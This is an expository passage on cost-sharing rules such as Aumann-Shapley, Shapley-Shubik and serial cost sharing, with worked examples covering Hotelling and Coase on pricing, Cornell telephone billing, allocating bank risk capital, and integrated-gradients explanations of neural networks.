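Buyers can manipulate technology as well as demand. If a rule pays for improvements, a buyer with two identities might claim a worse technology under one and collect a reward for improving on it under the other. Bahel and Trudeau prove that, among additive rules that meet two further basic conditions, only the public version is safe against both kinds of manipulation. An authority that wants to pay the transit country for its cooperation must therefore be able to check who owns what and how each participant produces.

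## What cost shares should achieve

The Shapley and Aumann-Shapley rules both recover the full cost from users, but economists have long disagreed about whether prices should do this. Suppose two towns share a waterworks that costs C = (x + y)^0.8, where x and y are the quantities of water they take. The cost function has degree 0.8, so prices equal to marginal cost recover only 80 percent of the cost. If the towns take 32 units in total, the cost is 16 and the marginal cost is 0.40. Charging 0.40 per unit raises 12.80 and leaves a deficit of 3.20. The Aumann-Shapley price is the average cost, 0.50.

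The argument for the lower price is that the higher one discourages people from using water they value at more than it costs to supply. A town that values another unit at 0.45 will buy it at 0.40 but not at 0.50, although supplying it costs only about 0.40. Samet and Tauman derived both prices from the same basic axioms, so choosing between them also requires a view of what prices are for.

### Who should cover a deficit

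The loss from charging more than marginal cost can be large. The imaginary telephone network costs 90 to set up and 1 per call. Suppose calls are divisible and users make 20 − p of them when the price per call is p. At a price of 10, they make 10 calls and pay 100 in total, which equals the network's cost. The table compares this with two other ways of charging.

| Charge | Calls | Users' gain after paying | Deficit | Gain minus deficit |
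|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 per call | 10 | 50 | 0 | 50 |
| 1 per call | 19 | 180.5 | 90 | 90.5 |
| 1 per call, plus fixed fees totaling 90 | 19 | 90.5 | 0 | 90.5 |

Recovering the set-up cost through the price of calls wastes 40.5, because users give up nine calls that are worth more to them than the calls cost to provide.

In *The General Welfare in Relation to Problems of Taxation*, first published in 1938, Hotelling (1990) argued that everything should sell at marginal cost, an idea he credited to the French engineer Jules Dupuit. Taxes on incomes, inheritances and the site value of land would pay the fixed costs of railroads, waterworks and power plants. Hotelling rejected the common assumption that "every tub must stand on its own bottom", meaning that each enterprise must cover its own costs, and called the new toll bridges around New York inefficient. In a follow-up, *The Relation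 of Prices to Marginal Costs in an Optimum System*, he described the implications for railways and electric power as "revolutionary".

The economist Ronald Coase replied in 1946 with an example in which a carrier takes goods from a central market along a separate road to each customer. Carrying more goods on a trip adds no cost, so the marginal cost is the market price of the goods. Under Hotelling's plan, taxpayers would pay the carriers. Coase proposed charging each customer a fixed sum for the trip and the market price for each unit. Customers could still buy more at marginal cost, but they would order a delivery only if it was worth its full cost to them.

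Coase argued that without that test, officials would have to guess which customers would have paid for a carrier and would never learn whether they were right. Hotelling had dismissed the question of whether a past investment was wise as a matter of history. Coase answered that planners who never learn the answer will make worse decisions about the next railway.

Coase also objected that the plan takes money from taxpayers and gives it to people who use goods with large fixed costs. Hotelling expected a wide range of public works to spread the benefits fairly evenly. Coase doubted this. He thought small towns with some public utilities would probably gain more than cities, where heavy use keeps average cost close to marginal cost, or remote places, which would get no service.

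Finally, most taxes distort choices too. Hotelling conceded in 1939 that an income tax is partly a tax on effort and saving, and preferred taxes on land rents, inheritances and windfalls. Coase replied that these might not raise enough. In the telephone example, a subsidy is better than charging 10 per call if raising 90 in taxes causes losses of less than 40.5, or 45 percent of the revenue. Coase did not find either Hotelling's plan or average-cost pricing clearly better, and argued only that two-part pricing was better than Hotelling's plan.

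But Coase used an example where every cost can be attributed to a single customer, and left common costs for later work. On the telephone network, someone has to decide how much of the 90 each user pays. If ten users are identical, a fee of 9 each works well, since each gains about 18 from calls at marginal cost. If one user gains only 5, the same fee drives that user away, although connecting them adds nothing to the set-up cost. Two-part pricing therefore needs a rule for sharing the fixed part.

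Another approach is to raise prices most where this reduces use least. Ramsey prices, named after the mathematician Frank Ramsey, do this. They are the prices that give the largest total gain while covering costs. If demand for each good depends only on its own price, the mark-up, as a share of the price, is inversely proportional to the elasticity of demand (the percentage by which demand falls when the price rises by one percent). For example, if two goods have a marginal cost of 1 and elasticities of 2 and 4, the first might sell for 1.67 and the second for 1.25, with mark-ups of 40 and 20 percent of the price.

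This may not be fair, because people pay more when they have no alternative. The economist W. Arthur Lewis pointed out that someone crossing a bridge to see a dying father would pay much more than someone crossing for the view. Young adds that poor families who need telephones for emergencies might subsidize businesses' long-distance calls.

Recovering the full cost from users is easiest to defend when nobody else can pay. Neighbors who build something for themselves have no taxpayers to cover a shortfall, so their shares must add up to the cost. Even when a subsidy is possible, outsiders can reasonably ask why they should pay for a service they do not use. Neither reason implies that a cost share is a good price for one more unit.

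### Rewarding cheaper production

The people who pay cost shares can often change the costs. If a firm's head office charges each division for shared facilities, a manager may try to reduce the division's charge instead of the firm's total cost.

Young (1985), in *Producer Incentives in Cost Allocation*, proposed that a product's unit charge should never rise when its marginal cost falls at every combination of outputs. If Fᵢ(q) and Gᵢ(q) are the marginal costs of product i under cost functions F and G, and Fᵢ(q) ≤ Gᵢ(q) for every list of quantities q, then the price of product i must be no higher under F than under G. Young proved, without assuming additivity, that the Aumann-Shapley rule is the only symmetric rule that recovers the total cost and meets this condition.

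Some natural rules fail the test. Suppose a firm scales all marginal-cost shares by the same percentage to recover its costs. It has two divisions, each making one unit of a different product. The first division's product costs 10 per unit, and making y units of the second division's product costs 10y². The total cost is 20, but the marginal-cost shares are 10 and 20, so the firm scales them down by a third and charges the first division 6.67.

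Now suppose the first division cuts its cost to 9 per unit, while the second becomes wasteful and spends 20 on every unit. The marginal-cost shares are 9 and 20, which add up to the total cost of 29 and so need no scaling. The first division's charge rises from 6.67 to 9, although its product now costs less to make. Under the Aumann-Shapley rule, its charge falls from 10 to 9.

The Shapley-Shubik rule also passes this test, because a product's share depends only on its own marginal costs. So symmetry in Young's theorem must require both that the products' names don't matter and that interchangeable goods have the same unit price. The Shapley-Shubik rule often charges different unit prices for such goods.

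Cost shares can reward a manager for reducing costs, but by too little to justify the effort. Suppose a firm's first division makes x = 3 units of one product and its second makes y = 4 units of another, at a total cost of (x + y)², or 49. The first division finds a way to reduce the cost to x² + y² + xy, or 37. Both products have lower marginal costs, and their Aumann-Shapley charges fall from 21 and 28 to 15 and 22. The firm saves 12, but the first division saves only 6. If the improvement takes effort worth 8 to that division, its manager has no reason to make it.

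### The stand-alone test

The stand-alone test, which is the core condition applied to costs, requires that no group pay more than it would alone. When the charges exactly recover the total cost, passing the test also means every group pays at least what it adds to the cost of serving everyone else, so no group subsidizes another.

The test matters for regulated monopolies. If customers for some products pay more than it costs to make those products alone, a competitor can take their business at a profit. The monopoly then has to serve its other customers at a loss if making all the products together costs no more than making the two groups of products separately.

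Under the Aumann-Shapley rule, the cost shares for the waterworks pass the test that no group pays more than it would by itself. Suppose one town takes 1 unit and the other takes 31. At 0.50 per unit, they pay 0.50 and 15.50, while separate waterworks would cost them 1 and about 15.60. No group can do better by itself because average cost falls as output grows.

*Value Allocation with Economies of Scale* (Spulber, 1986) shows that the Aumann-Shapley allocation is in the core of a benefit-sharing game when returns to scale do not decrease. The allocation matches the competitive one when the cost function is homogeneous of degree one.

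With several goods, economies of scale alone do not guarantee that costs can be divided so that no good is charged more than it would cost to make alone. For example, the cost function x + y + 2√(xy) has constant returns, but making one unit of each good costs 4 together and only 2 separately, because producing either good raises the cost of producing the other. Any division of the 4 therefore charges at least one good more than the 1 it would cost alone.

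The Aumann-Shapley prices do pass whenever making more of any good never raises the marginal cost of any good. To see why, take a group with quantities z, each no greater than the corresponding total in x. At every scale t, the marginal costs satisfy Cᵢ(tx) ≤ Cᵢ(tz). Multiplying by zᵢ, adding over the goods and averaging over t gives

p₁z₁ + … + pₙzₙ ≤ C(z),

if C(0) = 0. The left side is what the group pays, and the right side is what it would pay alone.

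When marginal costs rise, it may be impossible to charge each user no more than the cost of serving that user alone. Suppose two users want 1 and 3 units from a shared facility that costs t² for t units. The total is 16, but separate facilities would cost only 1 and 9. If the users have access to only one facility, a fair division needs some other standard.

### Paying less by demanding more

The main weakness of the Aumann-Shapley rule is that a user can reduce their bill by increasing their demand. This happens, for example, when supplying two users with x and y units of different goods costs xy/(x + y), the function that earlier described an output. If both users demand 1 unit, each pays 0.25. If the first user then demands 3 units, the total cost rises from 0.5 to 0.75, but that user's charge falls to 0.1875. The second user's charge rises to 0.5625, even though their demand has not changed.

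The first user's quantity has tripled, but the price per unit has fallen from 0.25 to 0.0625. Raising x changes the mix of goods along the whole line from zero, and the first good is now so plentiful that adding more of it costs little at any scale. A user who needs only 1 unit could therefore save money by ordering 3 and throwing away 2, even though this raises the total cost by half.

Marginal-product shares are identical here, so they have the same problem. The Shapley-Shubik rule avoids it. It splits this cost equally, so the first user's charge rises from 0.25 to 0.375. In general, if costs never fall as demand rises, a larger demand can't reduce what a user adds to the cost in any order of joining.

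This weakness does not arise when goods are interchangeable. The Aumann-Shapley charge is then the total cost multiplied by the user's share of total demand, and neither the cost nor the share falls when that user asks for more. The danger is greatest when the goods differ and the central office cannot tell whether a user needs the amount it orders.

### Serial cost sharing

When users share a technology with decreasing returns, one user's large demand can make the service expensive for everyone else under average-cost pricing. Moulin and Shenker (1992), in *Serial Cost Sharing*, proposed a rule that prevents this.

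Suppose n users have demands q₁ ≤ q₂ ≤ … ≤ qₙ for interchangeable goods. The user with the smallest demand pays an equal share of the cost if everyone wanted that amount:

C(nq₁)/n.

The next user pays the same amount plus an equal share, among the n − 1 users who want more, of the cost of raising all their demands to q₂:

C(nq₁)/n + [C(q₁ + (n − 1)q₂) − C(nq₁)]/(n − 1).

The calculation continues until everyone has what they asked for. For example, if the cost is t² and two users want 1 and 3 units, the first pays half of 2², or 2. The second also pays 2, plus the whole increase from 2² to 4², for a total of 14. Under both the Aumann-Shapley and Shapley-Shubik rules, they would pay 4 and 12.

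If the larger demand rises from 3 to 9, the smaller user's charge stays at 2 under serial cost sharing but rises from 4 to 10 under the other two rules. When marginal costs fall, however, the serial rule charges small users more than the others do. At the waterworks, the town that takes 1 unit would pay about 0.87 instead of 0.50, because it would share the cost of only the early, expensive units.

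*Monotonic Preference Aggregation Mechanisms for Buying a Shareable Resource* (Kamble and Walrand, 2018) describes all three rules as adding up marginal costs along one or more paths from zero. Under the serial rule, demands grow at the same speed, rather than in proportion or one at a time, and each stops when it reaches its final amount.

This description also extends the serial rule to different goods. The table applies it to C = xy/(x + y), with y = 1.

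| Rule | First user's charge, x = 1 | First user's charge, x = 3 | Second user's charge, x = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aumann-Shapley | 0.25 | 0.1875 | 0.5625 |
| Shapley-Shubik | 0.25 | 0.375 | 0.375 |
| Serial | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.25 |

Under the serial rule, the first user pays the full cost of the extra 2 units, and the second user's charge does not change.

Moulin and Shenker also studied what happens when users choose their demands. Suppose the cost of t units is t² and each of two users values every unit at 12. Their total gain is largest when each takes 3 units, for a net gain of 18 each. Under average-cost pricing, each takes 4 and gains only 16, because part of the cost of an extra unit falls on the other user. The Shapley-Shubik charges are the same here. Both users would gain if both cut back to 3, but each would then want to take more. Under the serial rule, each user chooses 3, and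 neither user alone nor the pair together can do better by changing demands.

The serial rule can give a smaller total gain than average-cost pricing. If one user values each unit at 8 and the other at 12, they choose 2 and 4 units under the serial rule, for a combined net gain of 28. Under average-cost pricing they choose about 1.33 and 5.33 units, for a gain of about 30.2. The user with the lower value gains 8 under the serial rule and less than 2 under average-cost pricing. In this case the serial rule protects the smaller user and gives a stable outcome.

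Kamble and Walrand report that, for whole-number demands and rising marginal costs, a broad class of path rules leads to outcomes that no group of users can improve on by changing their demands together. They list the Aumann-Shapley rule as an example, but the case of two users who each take 4 units shows that the result cannot cover that rule. The direction of the Aumann-Shapley path depends on the users' demands, while the serial rule offers units in an order that does not.

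### What each rule gives up

Friedman and Moulin used four axioms to separate these rules:

- Scale invariance: charges do not depend on the units used to measure each good.
- Demand monotonicity: a user who asks for more never pays less.
- Upper bound: when goods are interchangeable, each user's charge has a cap.
- Average-cost pricing: when goods are interchangeable, every unit has the same price.

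The rules considered here are additive and charge nothing for demands that never affect the cost. *Axiomatic Attribution for Multilinear Functions* restates a theorem that every such rule either adds up marginal costs along a path or averages the results from several paths. The four axioms then narrow the choice of paths.

| Axiom | Aumann-Shapley | Shapley-Shubik | Serial |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scale invariance | Yes | Yes | No |
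| Demand monotonicity | No | Yes | Yes |
| Upper bound | No | No | Yes |
| Average-cost pricing | Yes | No | No |

Under the two conditions that Friedman and Moulin assumed throughout, only the Aumann-Shapley rule satisfies both scale invariance and average-cost pricing, and only the serial rule satisfies both demand monotonicity and the upper bound. The random-order rules are the only ones that satisfy both scale invariance and demand monotonicity. They charge each user the cost that user adds when users join in some order, or the average of that cost over several orders. Of these rules, only the Shapley-Shubik rule treats all users alike. Friedman and Moulin proved that no other combination of the four axioms is compatible with their two conditions.

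Changing the Aumann-Shapley rule to satisfy demand monotonicity while keeping average-cost pricing would therefore require giving up additivity or charging some users for demands that cause no cost.

The serial rule's dependence on units is serious when goods differ. In the last example, the first user wants 3 units and pays 0.5. If the seller measures that user's good in packs of three, both users want 1 unit, and demand grows along the Aumann-Shapley path. The first user's charge then falls to 0.1875, although only the unit of measurement has changed.

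The choice of units matters little for water, since everyone measures it in the same unit. The choice is then between charging the same price for every unit and protecting small users from the cost of large demands. For telephone calls and data storage, the serial rule requires someone to decide how much storage counts as one call. The Shapley-Shubik rule avoids that decision and discourages waste, but its charges can change when users merge or split their orders.

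### Efficiency or a balanced budget

An authority may need to ask who wants a service before it can divide the cost. In *Strategyproof Sharing of Submodular Access Costs*, Moulin and Shenker (1996) considered users who either get access to a network or do not, and who alone know what access is worth to them. They assumed that the cost of adding a user never rises as the network serves more people. Earlier work had shown that no procedure can always make honesty each user's best choice, serve the group with the largest net benefit, and cover costs exactly.

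For example, a cable costs 60 whether it serves one, two or three households. The households value access at 40, 25 and 15, or 80 in total, so serving all three creates a net gain of 20.

One procedure selects the best group to serve and gives each member a gain equal to the amount they add to the total, much like mechanisms that reward truthful reporting with full marginal products. Without either the first or the second household, the cable would not be worth building, so each of them gains the full 20. Without the third, the net gain would be 5, so the third gains 15. The three households pay 20, 5 and nothing. The authority collects 25 and has to get the other 35 elsewhere.

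The Shapley version balances the budget. It starts by offering access to all three households at 20 each. The third household declines, so the price for the other two rises to 30. The second then declines, so the first faces a price of 60, which is also too high. Nobody gets the cable, and the households lose the possible gain of 20.

Moulin and Shenker prefer procedures that balance the budget. The ones they study resist false reports by groups as well as by individuals, while the procedure that runs a deficit is vulnerable to groups. If the first two households both claimed to value access at 60, all three would get it free and the authority would have to pay the whole cost. Balanced procedures also leave the designer more freedom, because several ways of sharing costs resist false reports equally well. The only requirement is that nobody pays more when others join.

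Among these procedures, the Shapley version has the smallest worst-case loss. For the cable, the worst case is when the households value access at just under 60, 30 and 20. Nobody gets access, and the loss is almost 110 − 60 = 50, where 110 is the potential of the cost game. If the authority instead charged the whole cost to the first household on a fixed list that wanted access, three values just under 60 could produce a loss of almost 120. This is a reason to use the Shapley value that doesn't depend on fairness, but it applies only to someone who wants to limit the worst case. The procedure that serves the right households may still be better where a public authority can absorb deficits and users are unlikely to collude.

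Another option is to stop requiring honest reports. Young describes an auction in which each user names a price, the authority serves the group whose bids exceed the cost of serving it by the most, and each member of that group pays their bid. The households could bid 30, 20 and 10, which exactly covers the cost of the cable. Any household or group that lowered its bids would then lose access. This result is efficient and balances the budget, but the households have to find suitable bids without knowing one another's values. In experiments with cost data for a Swedish water system shared by six groups of municipalities, participants usually reached a division in or near the core within ten bids.

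## How the rules are used in practice

### Telephone bills at Cornell

Cornell University used the Aumann-Shapley rule to divide the cost of its internal telephone service. In *Internal Telephone Billing Rates*, Billera, Heath and Raanan (1978) looked for fair rates that would let an organization that buys a service in bulk recover the whole cost from many small users. They worked through an actual case in detail.

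The rule suits this problem because it treats small pieces of calls, not departments, as the players. Nobody has to estimate what it would cost to serve each group of departments on its own, and splitting a department in two doesn't change its total bill.

For example, suppose 10 calls are in progress throughout an eight-hour day and 4 throughout an eight-hour evening, which makes 80 hours of daytime calls and 32 hours of evening calls. The university pays $8 a day for each of its first 5 lines, $4 for each further line, and $0.50 for each hour of calls. It needs 10 lines, so it pays $60 for lines and $56 for calls, or $116 in total.

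If daytime and evening calls grow from zero in fixed proportion, daytime calls always determine how many lines the university needs. During the first half of this growth, another hour of daytime calls adds $1 to the cost of lines, because each $8 line serves eight hours. During the second half, it adds $0.50. The average is $0.75, and adding the $0.50 charge for use gives an Aumann-Shapley price of $1.25 an hour for daytime calls. Evening calls are priced at $0.50 an hour, for use alone. These prices recover the full $116. Marginal-cost prices would be $1.00 for daytime calls and $0.50 for evening calls, which would leave $20 unpaid.

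A rule like this gives callers a reason to wait until evening. But if enough of them waited to make evening the busier time, the entire cost of the lines would shift to evening calls.

In 1982, Samet and Tauman reported that Cornell had adopted the rule. This shows that a large organization could collect the data and calculate the bills, but it is weaker evidence that others would choose the rule, because Billera and colleagues all worked at Cornell. Showing that the rates improved anything would require comparing calls and costs before and after the change.

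### Popular rules and neglected ones

Wide use is not good evidence of merit either. Gary Biddle and Richard Steinberg, in the volume on cost allocation that Young edited, say the separable costs remaining benefits method is widely used for water projects. Japanese authorities used it for reservoirs that supply water, generate power and control floods. Yet Young and two colleagues compared it with several alternatives in 1982 and concluded that it may be "one of the worst". The method first charges each user what the project would save by leaving that user out, then divides the remaining cost in proportion to what each user would still gain from taking part. For the three airlines' runway, it gives charges of 2.4, 4.8 and 10.8, close to the Shapley charges of 2, 5 and 11.

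Companies also routinely divide costs without using the rules that theorists recommend. Biddle and Steinberg cite a 1981 survey in which 80 percent of firms charged their divisions for some of the cost of corporate management and service departments. Many firms base such charges on sales or assets. Biddle and Steinberg found that the methods in the theoretical literature had barely affected accounting practice. They did find a dispute at the aircraft maker McDonnell Douglas in which the Shapley value was one of several proposals for dividing costs and taxes.

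The neglect of the Shapley value in practice doesn't show that it is a bad rule. Accountants can be legally liable for the figures they publish, so they want data that others can verify. A firm's records cover only the groups of divisions that have actually worked together, but a Shapley calculation also needs cost estimates for all the other possible groups. Division managers often have to supply those estimates, and they can gain by misreporting them.

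Aumann-Shapley prices have had few applications too, although economists have recommended them for decades. Bogetoft, Hougaard and Smilgins (2016), in *Applied Cost Allocation*, suggest two reasons. The prices require an estimate of the cost function along the whole line from zero to actual output, and firms often spend more than the minimum cost given by that function.

In their numerical example, they observe the costs of five combinations of two products and use the cheapest ones to estimate the efficient cost of making 5 units of one product and 3 of the other. If they assume constant or decreasing returns to scale, the efficient cost is 8.25 and the products' shares are 6.49 and 1.76. If they assume constant returns, the cost is 7 and the shares are 6.25 and 0.75. Assuming constant returns therefore cuts the second product's share by more than half, even though the data are the same.

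If the firm spends 10 instead of 8.25, Bogetoft and colleagues raise both prices by the same percentage, treating the waste like a fixed cost. This covers the full cost but charges a well-run department for another's waste. When a firm's own figures help to shape the estimated cost function, the line from zero can run along a kink, which leaves several possible sets of prices. In that case, they suggest that managers rank the products to decide which should bear more of the cost. They illustrate the approach with 2011 data that the Danish water regulator had used in its first model for comparing the costs of waterworks.

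### Dividing a bank's capital

Banks hold capital to cover possible trading losses. They calculate how much they need with a risk measure, which reduces a portfolio's possible profits and losses to one number. The common ones include:

- Standard deviation, which measures how widely profits and losses vary around their average.
- Value at risk, which is the loss that a portfolio should exceed only rarely, for example 1 percent of the time.
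- Expected shortfall, which is the average loss in the worst cases, such as the worst 2.5 percent.

Losses at one trading desk often coincide with gains at another, so a bank usually needs less capital than its desks would need separately. The bank then has to decide how to divide the saving among the desks. Managers use the resulting capital figures to set risk limits and to compare each desk's profit with the capital it ties up.

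Suppose a bond desk and a stock desk make independent profits, with standard deviations of 3 and 4 million dollars. The variances of independent profits add, so the bank's variance is 9 + 16 = 25 and its standard deviation is 5. If the bank multiplies the bond desk's positions by u and the stock desk's by v, its risk is

R(u, v) = √(9u² + 16v²).

Doubling both u and v doubles R, so R has degree one. Expected shortfall also has degree one. Doubling every position doubles the profit or loss in every scenario, so the worst scenarios remain the worst and their average loss doubles. Value at risk doubles for the same reason.

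The Euler allocation gives each desk its marginal product, the rate at which the bank's risk rises as the desk grows. At u = v = 1, the rates are 9/5 = 1.8 for bonds and 16/5 = 3.2 for stocks, which add up to 5. According to *Sharpening Shapley Allocation*, Denault (2001) applied the Aumann-Shapley formula to risk by letting desks join a coalition at a fraction of their size. Because risk has constant returns here, that formula also gives 1.8 and 3.2.

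The Shapley value treats each desk as a whole. The bond desk adds 3 to the bank's risk if it comes first and 5 − 4 = 1 if it comes second, an average of 2. The stock desk adds 4 if it comes first and 5 − 3 = 2 if it comes second, an average of 3. The table also includes three simpler methods.

| Method | Bond desk | Stock desk | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk of each desk alone | 3 | 4 | 7 |
| Risk alone, scaled to the total | 2.14 | 2.86 | 5 |
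| Risk saved by closing the desk, scaled to the total | 1.67 | 3.33 | 5 |
| Shapley | 2 | 3 | 5 |
| Euler and Aumann-Shapley | 1.8 | 3.2 | 5 |

When the desks' profits are dependent, a desk's Euler share of the standard deviation of the bank's profit is the covariance of the desk's profit with the bank's, divided by that standard deviation. For expected shortfall, the share is the desk's average loss in the scenarios where the bank does worst. A desk that loses money only when the rest of the bank is doing well therefore needs little capital.

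### Which desk should grow

Dirk Tasche worked out formulas for several risk measures and defended the Euler allocation as a guide to which desks should grow. Suppose a bank has capital of $5 million, and its bond desk expects to earn $190,000 and its stock desk $310,000. The bank then expects to earn 10 percent on its capital.

| Allocation | Return on bond desk's capital | Return on stock desk's capital |
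|---|---|---|
| Euler | 10.6% | 9.7% |
| Shapley | 9.5% | 10.3% |

A bank using the Euler shares would expand the bond desk, while one using the Shapley shares would expand the stock desk. Only expanding the bond desk raises the bank's return. A small expansion adds profit and risk at the desk's own rates, and the desk's Euler share equals its rate of added risk. The bank's return therefore rises if the desk's return on its Euler share is above the bank's average.

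This argument applies only to small changes. Doubling the bond desk would lower the bank's return to about 9.6 percent, because the desk's marginal risk rises as it becomes a larger part of the bank. Closing the stock desk would also lower the return, to 6.3 percent ($190,000 on capital of $3 million), so the Euler figures do not mean that the bank should do so.

The Shapley value also depends on how the bank organizes its desks. If the stock desk splits into two identical halves whose profits always move together, the bond desk's Shapley share falls from 2 to about 1.87, although the bank's positions have not changed. The two halves together receive 3.13, while the undivided stock desk would receive 3. A bank that calculates Shapley shares separately for traders, desks and divisions will therefore find that the shares at one level do not add up to the shares at the next. *Sharpening Shapley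 Allocation* proposes several ways to make them agree and leaves the choice to the bank's managers. Euler shares avoid the problem because a desk's share is always the sum of its parts' shares.

### Desks that reduce risk

A desk that hedges other desks' positions can receive a negative share of the bank's total risk. Suppose two desks hold the same investment, each with a standard deviation of 5, and a hedging desk bets against it with a standard deviation of 2. The bank's total risk is 5 + 5 − 2 = 8, compared with 10 without the hedging desk.

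Denault expected negative shares to be rare enough to ignore. *Sharpening Shapley Allocation* offers two adjustments for banks that need positive figures. One replaces negative Shapley shares with zero, and the other drops their minus signs. Both then scale all the shares so that they add up to the total.

| Method | Each investing desk | Hedging desk |
|---|---|---|
| Euler | 5 | −2 |
| Shapley | 4.33 | −0.67 |
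| Shapley, with negative shares set to zero | 4 | 0 |
| Shapley, with minus signs dropped | 3.71 | 0.57 |

The last method charges the hedging desk for reducing the bank's risk. If the desk doubled its hedge, total risk would fall from 8 to 6, but the desk's charge would rise from 0.57 to 0.92. Setting negative shares to zero is less harmful, though the desk still gets no credit for reducing risk.

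Even the unadjusted Shapley value assigns the hedging desk and one investing desk a total risk of 3.67, more than the 3 they would have as a separate bank. When risk is measured by standard deviation, the Euler allocation never assigns a group more than its own risk, because the group's share is its own standard deviation multiplied by its correlation with the whole bank, and a correlation cannot be greater than one.

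### The comparison under Basel rules

*Sharpening Shapley Allocation* nevertheless recommends the Shapley value as the best compromise between simplicity, mathematical properties, representation of risk and computing time. Marco Scaringi and Marco Bianchetti, who wrote it, worked on risk management at the Italian bank Intesa Sanpaolo. They compared the main allocation methods on simplified cases and on realistic trading portfolios under two sets of capital rules, Basel 2.5 and its successor, the Fundamental Review of the Trading Book (FRTB).

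The usual objection to the Shapley value is that it takes too much computation. With 30 desks, an exact calculation requires computing the risk of more than a billion groups. Scaringi and Bianchetti instead draw random orders in which the desks join and average each desk's contributions. Ten thousand orders of 30 desks require only 300,000 risk calculations, and the work grows in proportion to the number of desks. The shares still add up to the total. In their tests, the estimates converged well enough to make the method practical for tens of business units.

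The Euler allocation needs far fewer calculations, but it can be unstable when the risk measure is value at risk. A desk's share is then its average loss in the cases where the bank's loss exactly equals the value at risk. Banks often estimate value at risk from a limited set of past days, and a single day may determine the estimate. Suppose the bank lost 10 on that day, of which the bond desk lost 9 and the stock desk 1. If new data move the estimate to a day when the bank lost 10.1, of which the bond desk lost 2 and the stock desk 8.1, the total hardly changes but the shares nearly reverse.

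Statistical smoothing can reduce these jumps by giving some weight to days with similar losses. Some simpler approximations avoid the jumps, but their shares may not add up to the total. Expected shortfall is less sensitive because it averages several bad days, but at the 2.5 percent level a year of 250 trading days provides only about six of them. The Shapley value does not require derivatives, and it averages over many groups of desks whose worst days may differ, so a single day is likely to have less influence.

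The recommendation is therefore reasonable for a bank that wants a report on its current risks and has to use value at risk. It is less convincing for a bank that wants to know which desk to expand or how to reward hedging. The comparison covers only the methods' properties and the figures they produce, so it cannot show whether managers who use Shapley shares make better decisions.

### Where capital rules lose degree one

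Actual capital requirements may not be homogeneous of degree one even when the underlying risk measure is. Under Basel 2.5, one part of the requirement for banks that use their own models is the larger of the latest value at risk and a multiple, at least three, of its average over the past 60 business days.

If value at risk has been 10 every day and the multiplier is three, this part of the requirement is 30. Doubling all positions for one day raises the 60-day average only to about 10.17 and the requirement to 30.5, so marginal-product shares based on today's positions add up to just 0.5. The Aumann-Shapley shares also add up to 0.5, because the other 29.5 would remain if the bank held nothing today, like a fixed cost. The requirement is homogeneous of degree one if the bank scales its positions on all 60 days together. The bank can then use the Euler allocation, but the shares measure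 the cost of keeping a position for months rather than the cost of holding it today.

Under the standard formula in FRTB, banks calculate capital for most market risks with low, medium and high correlations and use the largest result. Doubling every position doubles all three results, so the capital requirement is still homogeneous of degree one. But if two results are tied for the largest, a slight change in one desk's positions can change which correlations apply, and every desk's marginal product can jump.

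Large positions can also be disproportionately risky because they are hard to sell quickly. Suppose the bank with the bond and stock desks adds a charge of 0.5u² for bonds, so doubling the bond position quadruples the charge. This raises total capital to 5.5. The marginal-product shares are 2.8 for bonds and 3.2 for stocks, which add up to 6, while the Aumann-Shapley shares of 2.3 and 3.2 add up to total capital.

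### Explaining a model's output

The same formulas can divide a machine-learning model's prediction among its inputs. *Sharpening Shapley Allocation* cites a 2021 study of neural networks that fit an option-pricing model to market data. In that study, Brigo and colleagues found that Shapley values could help in choosing a network's design and in explaining which of the pricing model's parameters mattered most.

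In 2017, Mukund Sundararajan, Ankur Taly and Qiqi Yan introduced a method called integrated gradients. It compares a model's output F(x) with its output at a baseline b, such as an entirely black image. The share of input i is

(xᵢ − bᵢ) · ∫₀¹ Fᵢ(b + t(x − b)) dt,

where Fᵢ is the rate at which the output changes with input i. If the baseline is zero, this is the Aumann-Shapley formula, a connection that Sundararajan and colleagues pointed out. The shares add up to F(x) − F(b).

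A model's output may stop responding to an input that has already had a large effect. The final rate of change is then zero, so multiplying the input by that rate would give it no credit. Integrated gradients give it credit because they average the rate along the whole line from the baseline to the final inputs, including the earlier part where the input did change the output.

Some networks don't need the averaging. Many networks use a function called ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero, so doubling its input doubles its output. A network that only combines weighted sums with ReLU therefore has degree one, provided it adds no constants, known as biases. With a zero baseline, integrated gradients then reduce to each input times the output's rate of change with respect to that input. Robin Hesse, Simone Schaub-Meyer and Stefan Roth used this fact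 in 2021 to design networks without biases, for which a single gradient calculation gives the exact shares.

For example, a small network has the output

max(0, 2x − y) + max(0, y − x).

At x = 3 and y = 4, the output is 2 + 1 = 3. Output rises with x at a rate of 1 and does not change with a small change in y. Both methods therefore give 3 to x and nothing to y.

Adding a bias of −1 to the first term makes it max(0, 2x − y − 1) and lowers the output to 2. The rates of change at (3, 4) are the same as before, so input times gradient still gives shares of 3 and 0, which add up to 3 rather than 2. On the path from zero to (3, 4), the first term contributes nothing until halfway, so integrated gradients now give 0 to x and 2 to y. Under integrated gradients, the bias has therefore moved all the credit from x to y.

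Other common components of neural networks are also not homogeneous of degree one, including the functions that turn a network's final scores into probabilities. In networks with these components, the two methods generally give different results, and integrated gradients require calculations at many points along the line.

The choice of baseline can matter as much as the choice of method. With a black baseline, a black pixel has xᵢ − bᵢ = 0 and receives no share, even if the model relies on that pixel being black to recognize a dark object. Switching to a white baseline would leave white pixels with no share instead. The shares add up to the change in output with either baseline, so users cannot rely on exhaustion to choose a baseline.

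## Whether a marginal product measures what someone contributed

John Bates Clark's claim that competition gives every agent of production the wealth it creates combines three theses: competition pays each input its marginal product, this marginal product is what the input produced, and the input's owner therefore deserves it. According to Pullen's *A Linguistic Analysis of the Marginal Productivity Theory of Distribution* (2001), Clark thought that paying an input anything other than its own product would be "institutional robbery", and his son reported that his father considered this ethical conclusion his most important contribution.

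Each thesis can fail on its own. In a town with a single employer, workers may have to accept wages below their marginal product. A thief can produce something with stolen tools and not deserve it. Even if every worker's wage equals their marginal product, someone still has to show that the worker produced that amount.

The economist Milton Friedman later defended market incomes with a similar principle, "To each what he and the instruments he owns produces." *Marginal Productivity Theory versus* (2025) argues that most critics of this principle dispute the wrong part. They doubt that real markets are competitive or that people acquired their property justly, but accept that marginal products are what people produce.

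### One more worker with the same tools

When the firm that produces L^(3/4) · K^(1/4) uses 16 units of labor and 16 of capital, one more unit of labor raises its output by about 0.744. Clark reasoned that because only labor changed, the increase is labor's own product.

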